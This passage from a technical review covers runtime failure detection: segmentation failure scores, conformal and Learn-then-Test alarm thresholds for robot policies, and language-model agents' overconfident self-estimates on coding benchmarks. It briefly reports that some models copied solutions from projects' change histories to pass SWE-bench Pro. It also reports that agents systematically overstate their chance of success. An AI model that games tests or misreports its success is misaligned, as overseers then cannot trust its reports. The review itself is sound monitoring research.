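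The advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes resembled the old ones, and it reversed when the right label was still available. On new sub-classes of CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for the top probability. An operator who expects both new classes and ordinary errors may therefore need two detectors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a combination for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another checks for images unlike the training data, and a third checks for signs that the model itself is failing.

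### Medical image segmentation

Segmentation models label every point in an image, for example to outline the prostate in an MRI scan. Their errors are usually a matter of degree. Researchers often measure an outline's quality by its Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The risk of accepting an outline is then 1 minus its Dice score, and AURC is the average risk of the accepted outlines, averaged again over all coverages.

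AURC can penalize a serious ranking mistake more than a trivial one in this setting. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of four outlines with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in a perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation by the same amount as swapping the last two, but the first swap raises AURC by 0.1 and the second by only 0.002.

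Zenk and colleagues compared failure predictors on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and Covid lung lesions. Most of the test sets included scans from new hospitals or scanners, or more patients with a different grade of tumour. The best method overall was to train five networks and use the average Dice score between all pairs of their outlines as the confidence score. Using several dropout passes of one network instead came a close second.

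On the kidney and Covid scans, the five-network method lowered AURC by more than 0.1 compared with averaging a single network's entropy over the image. The five networks also produced better outlines than one network, so better ranking doesn't explain the whole difference. Like any ensemble, the method can miss errors that its networks share. In one scan, the networks all outlined a kidney that was not there, and the method did not flag the error.

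Separate models trained to predict the Dice score often came third, but they did poorly on the Covid scans and on the prostate scans, where they had only 26 training cases. The Mahalanobis distance from the segmentation network's features was not among the best failure predictors on most datasets, but it came first on most of them when Zenk and colleagues tested the same methods on detecting unfamiliar scans. This repeats the FD-Shifts result for a different kind of model.

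*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Mahalanobis distance can work well if it is computed from features of the predicted outline instead of the whole scan. One score is the distance between the outline's shape features, such as roundness and maximum diameter, and those of correct outlines. Another draws the outline on the image and uses DINOv3, a general-purpose image network that needs no further training, to extract features from the area it covers. Neither score requires access to the segmentation model's internals.

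They also question the usual practice of ranking cases from all hospitals together. Suppose one hospital's outlines have Dice scores near 0.9 and another's have scores near 0.2. A detector that only recognises the second hospital's scanner would rank the combined cases almost perfectly but do no better than guessing within either hospital. This could have happened in the prostate test, where average Dice scores ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another. The table gives excess AURC multiplied by 100, both for all the prostate cases together and calculated within each hospital and then averaged.

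| Basis of the score | All hospitals together | Within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with labelled reference scans | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| DINOv3 features under the outline, with the outline drawn on the image | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| DINOv3 features under the outline, without the drawing | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| DINOv3 features of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The first method aligns a new scan with each reference scan, transfers the predicted outline to the reference scan, and measures how well it matches the reference outline. Features of the whole image did poorly because they reflected the look of a hospital's scans more than the accuracy of the outline. Agreement among five networks scored 3.7 within hospitals. With only 86 test cases from five hospitals, the test was too small to show which of the leading methods is best. On a larger set of 320 scans of the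 hippocampus, a part of the brain, agreement among networks still did slightly better than both new scores within hospitals.

The relevant column depends on who receives the alarms. A central team that checks scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospital's scans the system is likely to fail on, while a radiologist at one hospital needs to know which of that hospital's scans to check.

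Failure prediction is less reliable for models that learn a segmentation task from a few examples supplied with each request. In *Context Matters* (2026), a classifier trained to detect such a model's failures had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.80 on four medical datasets. For outlines of the femur in hip X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with one example to 0.92 with 32. For outlines of the pelvis in hip X-rays, the AUROC stayed near chance and fell when the model received many examples.

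### The choice of baseline

A failure predictor can also look good because the tester compared it with a weak alternative. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested three models that label street scenes. They counted a predicted region, such as one labelled "car", as a failure if it did not overlap any real object of that class. They used a simple second model to estimate each region's probability of failure from its size, shape and softmax probabilities. They then tested whether MetaSeg, an established error predictor, selected better regions to keep than the simple model did.

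MetaSeg left fewer failures among the accepted regions than the simple model did in all twelve comparisons when the simple model ranked regions by the entropy of its estimates. MetaSeg had no established advantage when the simple model ranked regions directly by their estimated probability of failure. Entropy is a poor choice because it measures how uncertain the prediction of failure is, not how likely failure is. A region with a 95% chance of failure has the same entropy as one with a 5% chance, so ranking by entropy treats them as equally safe.

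For one of the street-scene models, MetaSeg had a slightly higher AUROC than the simple estimate (0.842 compared with 0.838). But when Kang and colleagues used each method to choose which 90% of the regions to keep in each image, 24.7% of the regions MetaSeg kept were failures, compared with 24.5% for the simple estimate. The AUROC pools all regions, while the failure rate gives each image equal weight. A system that must decide which regions to keep in each image needs to be tested with a per-image measure like this failure rate.

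## Can an alarm come with a guarantee, and does it hold for robots?

An alarm can come with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, missed failures, or both, if new cases resemble the ones the tester used to set its threshold. In tests on robots, such limits held for familiar tasks. No formal guarantee covers unfamiliar tasks, and the alarms often exceeded their limits on those.

### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

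A tester who counts errors in a sample can calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. In the example of 100,000 inputs, the monitor accepted 95,000 answers and 100 of them were wrong, so the selective risk in the sample was 0.105%. If the true rate were 0.124%, a sample of this size would contain 100 errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true selective risk is below 0.124%.

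This calculation is valid only for a threshold chosen in advance. If the tester tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the best, it may have done well only by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) solved this by trying few thresholds and making each test stricter. The operator chooses a target for the selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee is wrong. The procedure has three steps.

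1. Sort m labelled examples by confidence score and put the threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the errors among the answers above the threshold. Find the error rate b at which so few errors would occur with probability δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. This is the upper bound on the selective risk.
3. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the remaining range each time.

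With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps. The bound computed at each step has at most a δ/13 chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of the 13 is wrong is at most δ. The guarantee requires new inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution as the examples. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, because a poor score only reduces the coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the top softmax probability and set δ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, their classifier accepted 78.6% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. With a target error rate of 2%, a ResNet-50 accepted 59.4% of test images and got 1.89% of those wrong.

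However, the reported bounds look too tight for 99.9% confidence. On the CIFAR-10 images used to set the threshold, about 31 of the 3,911 accepted answers were wrong (0.79%). From these figures, the formula in step 2 gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, it gives about 2.3%, not 2%. The method is still valid, but an operator who needs 99.9% confidence would have to accept fewer answers.

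### Conformal thresholds

Split conformal calibration sets a threshold using only the ranks of past scores. Suppose a robot has completed 99 runs successfully, and the operator wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. A monitor produces a failure score at every moment of a run.

1. Record the highest failure score in each of the 99 runs.
2. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest.
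3. Use the k-th number as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, n is the number of runs and α is the false-alarm target. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The alarm sounds if the score in a new run rises above the 90th number. If the new run is also a success, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places among the other 99. Ten of those places are above the 90th number, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. With fewer than nine successful runs, k would be larger than n, and no threshold could guarantee a 10% false alarm rate.

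The argument assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Another attempt at the same task with the same robot roughly meets this condition, but a different task or a worn gripper may violate it.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the operator might have collected. If the operator repeated the calibration many times, the true false-alarm rate would vary by about three percentage points around 10% and would exceed 10% in about 46% of the repetitions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stronger in this respect, because it holds for the particular threshold in use with probability 1 − δ.

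A conformal threshold calibrated on successful runs gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the same 10% limit on false alarms but catch only about 10% of failures.

The operator can instead calibrate on failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a grasping robot, limiting the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert. With N unsafe examples, such a method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1), as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Its tests on a simulated quadcopter used 25 unsafe flights, which allow a limit of about 3.8%. Adding data from safe flights reduced false alarms while keeping the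 guarantee. A limit on misses alone isn't enough either, because an alarm that always sounds would satisfy it.

### Bounding several error rates at once

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to limit several error rates together. For each candidate threshold, the tester tries to disprove the hypothesis that it breaks at least one of the limits.

Suppose the operator wants false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and timely alarms in at least 35% of failed ones. At one threshold, the alarm sounds in 8 of 80 successful runs and sounds in time in 50 of 100 failed runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the probability of eight or fewer false alarms would be 0.013. If the true detection rate were 35%, the probability of 50 or more timely alarms would be 0.0015. The threshold's p-value is the larger of the two, 0.013. If this were the only candidate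 threshold and δ were 0.1, it would qualify.

If a tester tries many thresholds, some would pass by luck, so the tester must correct for the number of tests. One method is to fix an order for the thresholds before looking at the data, test each at level δ, and stop at the first that fails. A tester who doesn't know where the good thresholds are can start from several places and divide δ among them. With 40 starting points, the p-value must be at most 0.0025 to certify the 20% limit. The threshold above fails because its eight false alarms (10%) give a larger p-value. With six false alarms (7.5%), the p-value would be 0.0018 and the threshold would pass.

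The tester may use any threshold that qualifies, such as the one that catches the most failures. If none qualifies, the method returns no threshold, so the operator learns that the monitor and the data can't support the requested limits. In practice, the rate of broken limits can closely match δ. When Angelopoulos and colleagues limited two error rates at once on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.1, the procedure broke a limit in about 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

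### Warning signs in robot policies

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. An alarm can prevent a failure only if it sounds before the robot drops a cup or knocks over a bowl.

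Many VLAs plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposed a monitor called STAC, which samples many plans at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts of consecutive plans differ. Large differences indicate erratic behaviour. But a robot can also pursue the wrong action steadily, and STAC caught fewer than half of these failures. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that judges from images whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, detected 93% of failures and raised the false-alarm rate by 7%.

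SAFE uses the VLA's internal features instead. Gu and colleagues trained a small network on successful and failed runs, the usual way to build an error predictor, and labelled every moment of a failed run as failing. Because the network's scores can rise and fall in a normal run, they used a version of conformal calibration whose threshold changes over time with the average and spread of the scores in successful runs.

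On tasks they had not been trained on, the two versions of SAFE had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 over four simulated tests. The best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance computed from the same features, reached 0.74. STAC had the best AUROC of any method for one VLA, 0.85, but was no better than guessing for another, at 0.48. Gu and colleagues gave STAC 10 sampled plans per step instead of the original 256, because sampling is slow. Even 10 plans took one VLA 2.2 times as long as a single plan, while SAFE added less than 1% to the running time.

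Other monitors combine two signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, because one score reliably detects erratic behaviour and the other can detect a failure before that behaviour starts. If each threshold alone is guaranteed to cause false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs, requiring both signals keeps that guarantee, but accepting either could raise the rate to 20%.

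The AUROC in the SAFE tests uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm raised after the robot drops a cup counts as much as one raised before. Gu and colleagues also compared the average time of their alarms with the average time of failure, and *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar comparison on unseen tasks. But the average alarm can come before the average failure even when many alarms are late, if others come very early.

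### Learning from the period before failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked each alarm against the time of failure in that run. They collected 3,180 simulated episodes of two VLAs attempting 228 tasks, 1,537 of which ended in failure. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark on the videos when each failure began. This was the earliest moment the mistake became apparent or, if there was no single mistake, the moment a human operator would have taken over. All the annotation cost less than $50.

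Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network with a memory. At each step, it reads the VLA's internal features for two camera views and the instruction, and updates a failure score. This takes 0.12 milliseconds, while the VLA takes 54 milliseconds to plan its next actions.

Podolinsky and colleagues differ from SAFE in which steps they count as failing during training. They labelled every step up to the failure as failing and discarded the steps after it. They reasoned that features from after a failure teach a monitor to detect runs that have already failed, rather than runs that are about to fail.

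The table shows the share of failures that each method flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and random alarms would score at most 20. LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X are simulated sets of household tasks, and π0.5 and GR00T are the two VLAs. "Seen" means new attempts at tasks the monitor was trained on.

| Test | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | Mahalanobis distance, seen | Mahalanobis distance, unseen |
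|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 | 85.7 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 | 70.7 | 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 69.6 | 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 64.4 | 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

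On seen tasks, VLA-TuG had no consistent advantage. Its clearest gain was on new skills, such as pushing a button when no training task involved a button. The training labels seem to matter most there. When Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as failing, as SAFE does, VLA-TuG's score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. On the real robot, its lead over SAFE was far smaller than the variation between tests, and disappeared when the marked failure times were moved one second later.

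All three methods in the table did much worse on unseen tasks. This may be because a monitor can do well on seen tasks by recognising the ones the robot often fails, much as a detector can recognise a hospital whose scans are hard to outline. Recognising those tasks doesn't help the monitor predict failures on a new one.

### Joint limits on false alarms and early detection

Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set VLA-TuG's threshold, with δ = 0.1 and 40 starting points. They ran the experiment 14 times, dividing the LIBERO-X data differently each time, and tried seven false-alarm targets. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the experiments. They compared it with two conformal methods, which limit only false alarms. The table shows the conformal method that uses each run's highest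 score, as in the example with 99 runs.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified, of 14 | False-alarm target held on unseen tasks | Early-detection target held on unseen tasks | Conformal: false-alarm target held on seen tasks | Conformal: false-alarm target held on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 | – | – | 57% | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 86% | 71% | 57% | 14% |
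| 20% | 35% | 7 | 71% | 57% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 75% | 75% | 57% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 60% | 80% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 40% | 90% | 71% | 0% |

On seen tasks, every certified run met both targets. The conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs, and the time-varying version that SAFE uses met it in 50–79%.

The conformal figures are consistent with the method working as intended. It limits the average false-alarm rate over many calibrations, so individual runs should exceed the target nearly half the time. At the 20% target, its average rate on seen tasks was 19.2%, as the theory predicts. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee but catches fewer failures. At the same target, it flagged 58% of failures in time on seen tasks, compared with 73% for the conformal method.

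Learn-then-Test did not certify a threshold in any of the 14 runs at the 10% target, or in four to seven of the runs at each of the other targets. Podolinsky and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the operator finds out before using the robot that the monitor can't meet the requirements. But the number of runs without a certified threshold depends on how they chose the early-detection targets. They required each one to be certifiable in at least half of the runs, so at most seven runs could go without a threshold, except where no early-detection target qualified. Stricter early-detection targets would have left more runs without one.

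The certified targets are also modest. At the 15% false-alarm target, the method guarantees early detection of only 15% of failures, which alarms on a random 15% of runs could achieve. At the 20% target, it guarantees 35%. Those two limits imply that at least 71% of alarms are true, but the figure is that high only because about 58% of the runs were failures. If 5% of runs failed, the same limits would guarantee that at least 8% of alarms are true.

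### Why new tasks have no guarantee

Both methods' guarantees depend on new runs coming from the same source as the calibration runs. A successful attempt at an unfamiliar task can look suspicious throughout, so its highest score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. At the 20% target, the conformal method's average false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% on seen tasks to 37.2% on unseen ones.

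On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the conformal method at the same targets and 0–29% for the time-varying version. Much of this advantage probably comes from a safety margin. To certify a 20% limit with high confidence, Learn-then-Test chose thresholds that gave false alarms in only 10.4% of successful runs on seen tasks, which left room for the rate to rise. Setting a lower target gives the conformal method a similar margin. With a 10% target, it raised false alarms in 15.6% of successful runs on unseen tasks and caught 35% of failures in time. Learn-then-Test with a 20% target had almost the same results, at 15.5% and 37%, although its averages cover only the seven certified runs.

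The percentages for unseen tasks are rough because the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks. Anyone who applies the certified rates to a new task is at best guessing that the margin is wide enough.

To get a guarantee for new tasks, an operator would have to sample tasks, not just runs. They could calibrate on one successful run from each of 99 tasks that the monitor had not trained on. The 10% limit would then apply to a successful run of another task drawn at random from the same population. It still wouldn't cover kinds of task missing from that population, and collecting data on so many tasks with a real robot would be expensive.

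Podolinsky and colleagues had only eight tasks on their real robot, and 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration. That was too little data for Learn-then-Test to certify any pair of targets in at least half of the runs, so the joint guarantee remains untested outside simulation. They did show that an alarm can come early enough to be useful. In one demonstration, the alarm paused the robot when it was about to miss a toy mushroom, a correction moved its wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the robot picked it up. They chose the corrections by simple rules and did not measure how often the corrections work.

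## Can language model agents tell when they will fail?

Language model agents can predict their own failures only weakly. A language model is a network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. In a test on difficult programming tasks in early 2026, three agents predicted success two to three and a half times as often as they achieved it, and they were hardly more confident on tasks they completed than on tasks they failed. Some newer models give more realistic estimates on average, but they aren't consistently better at identifying which tasks they will fail.

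### What signals does a language model give?

At each step, a language model uses a softmax to compute a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This probability works well as a confidence score when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice exam. In a longer answer, it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing, because "Paris" and "She was born in Paris" split the probability of the same answer.

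Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten answers about someone's birthplace all have different wordings, but six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice. The entropy is 2.30 if we count wordings and 0.90 if we count meanings. If all ten meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be zero even if the person was born in Lyon, so the method misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

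The user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Another option is a probe, a small model that learns to predict errors from the language model's internal features, as SAFE does for robots.

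Many users have access to only some of these signals. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on stated confidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because, they write, the interfaces to models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't expose token probabilities or internal features. They call it the only method available to ordinary users, but anyone willing to pay for extra runs can also run a task several times and compare the results.

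### Why is a long task harder to judge than one answer?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends P(IK) from answering a question to completing a task. It defines P(IS), where IS stands for "I succeed", as the probability that an agent built on a particular model completes a task, given the information available when the estimate is made.

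Small misjudgments about each step can make this estimate very inaccurate. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their chance of success isn't simply the product of the chances for each step, but the estimate then also has to account for how often the repairs work.

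The signals that suit single answers are also harder to use with agents. A faulty program can consist entirely of probable tokens. Two correct programs can look completely different, which makes it hard to group repeated attempts by meaning. Some causes of failure appear only in long runs. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 five machine learning research projects, three times each, and the agent improved on the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs. The causes of failure they list include poor time management, limits on how much text the model can process, and overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

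The way developers grade models may make matters worse. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this kind of grading encourages models to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, which is Chow's rule applied to an exam. However, grading better explains why models attempt tasks they will probably fail than why they state high confidence, since an agent could still submit its best attempt and report a 20% chance of success.

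### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify real software projects. On average, a task required changing 107 lines in about four files. An agent succeeded if its patch (its changes to the code) passed the benchmark's tests.

A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task description and could explore the project's files. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch and the modified files. Another version also gave its estimate after the work, but was told to look for bugs first.

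| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

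Every average in the table is far above the actual success rate. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of the predictions for successful tasks were below 30%. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates for GPT's patches than for Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

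Predictions made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, although the agent had less information. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern, but the earlier estimate would be better in all three of three independent comparisons one time in eight if seeing the patch made no difference.

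Their explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the task's difficulty. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the setting's correct internal name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

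Estimates made during a run usually fell as the run went on, whether it succeeded or failed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. It dropped by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so the decline was a slightly misleading sign of failure. An operator who stopped runs when Claude's estimate fell would have stopped many that were going to succeed. Gemini's estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, while GPT's AUROC stayed near 0.53.

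The estimates in the experiment may have been worse than they would be in practice, because the estimating agents could read files but not run code. They therefore could not see test results. A programmer's agent can usually run its own tests, and a failed test is much stronger evidence than a careful reading of the patch.

### What did searching for bugs change?

Asking the agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, but it did not help GPT distinguish successes from failures. GPT's average estimate fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones. This reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.58 to 0.55.

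Recalibration reduced GPT's calibration error much further, to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through a fitted S-shaped curve. Because the curve is strictly increasing, the AUROC stays at 0.58. The original estimates barely separate successes from failures, so most of the recalibrated ones must lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%, and they are little help in choosing which patches to check.

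The error of 0.01 is probably too low. Even if the recalibrated estimates were exactly right, the success rate in a fresh sample of 100 tasks would typically differ from their average by about four percentage points. An error of only one point suggests that Kaddour and colleagues fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 tasks.

For the other two models, the search for bugs may have produced new information. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 points on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8 points. But the difference between the reductions on failed and successful tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one case, a patch added an identifier to a list of fields that the software retrieves from its database, and an agent gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent that searched for bugs found that another part of the program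 would still leave the identifier out of its output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Combining estimates can improve the ranking while making calibration worse. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after the work, each model had its best AUROC (0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude) but also its highest calibration error (0.44 and 0.46).

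Comparing predictions from several models wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models searched for bugs, their predictions matched on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

### What if the benchmark marks correct work as wrong?

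Some of the apparent overconfidence in these results could come from faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

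Many of the faults make the benchmark reject correct work. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. An agent that predicts success on such a task may be right about its patch, but the benchmark marks the patch as a failure, which makes the prediction look overconfident.

If 30 of the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used were broken, with tests that rejected every patch, and the agents really did as well on those as on the other 70, the real success rates would be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. The agents' estimates after the work would still be too high by 23, 46 and 22 percentage points.

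Even if the agents had solved all 30 broken tasks and the tests had rejected every solution, the real success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the predicted 73%, 77% and 61%. If 34 tasks were broken, which matches the proportion the engineers found, the same assumption would make Claude's overconfidence disappear. But it is unrealistic to assume that the tests reject every solution to a broken task. OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must pass some of the broken ones.

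Other faults make the benchmark accept bad work. The engineers found that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Correcting these faults would lower the measured success rates and so increase the measured overconfidence.

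Faulty labels can also hide an agent's ability to rank its own work, because they count correct work as failure. Evidence comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), the online companion to the study by Rabanser and colleagues, gives results with and without those tasks. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a success rate of 51.6% on the original set and 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75, so the faulty tasks had hidden about half of its advantage over guessing.

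If faults in SWE-bench Pro hid the same proportion, the true AUROCs after the work would be about 0.66 for GPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.60 for Claude. These are better than the published figures, but many of the patches with the highest estimates would still fail. The comparison is rough because removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench also changed which tasks the model had to judge.

### How do later models compare?

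Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. They measured four aspects of reliability:

- consistency across repeated runs
- robustness to changed conditions
- predictability
- safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent breaks rules

The agent attempted the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, processing files and reasoning over several steps. After each task, the agent reviewed its own history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

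They calculated three scores for predictability, and higher is better for each:

- **Calibration:** 1 minus the expected calibration error.
- **Discrimination:** the AUROC of the stated confidence.
- **Brier score:** 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. This reflects both calibration and ranking.

In the table, the figures for GAIA, Google's models, GPT-5.5, and the τ-bench runs by Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 come from the tracker. For comparison, the last column shows the Brier score calculated by giving every task the same confidence, equal to the model's actual success rate.

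| Benchmark and model | Success rate | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
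| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
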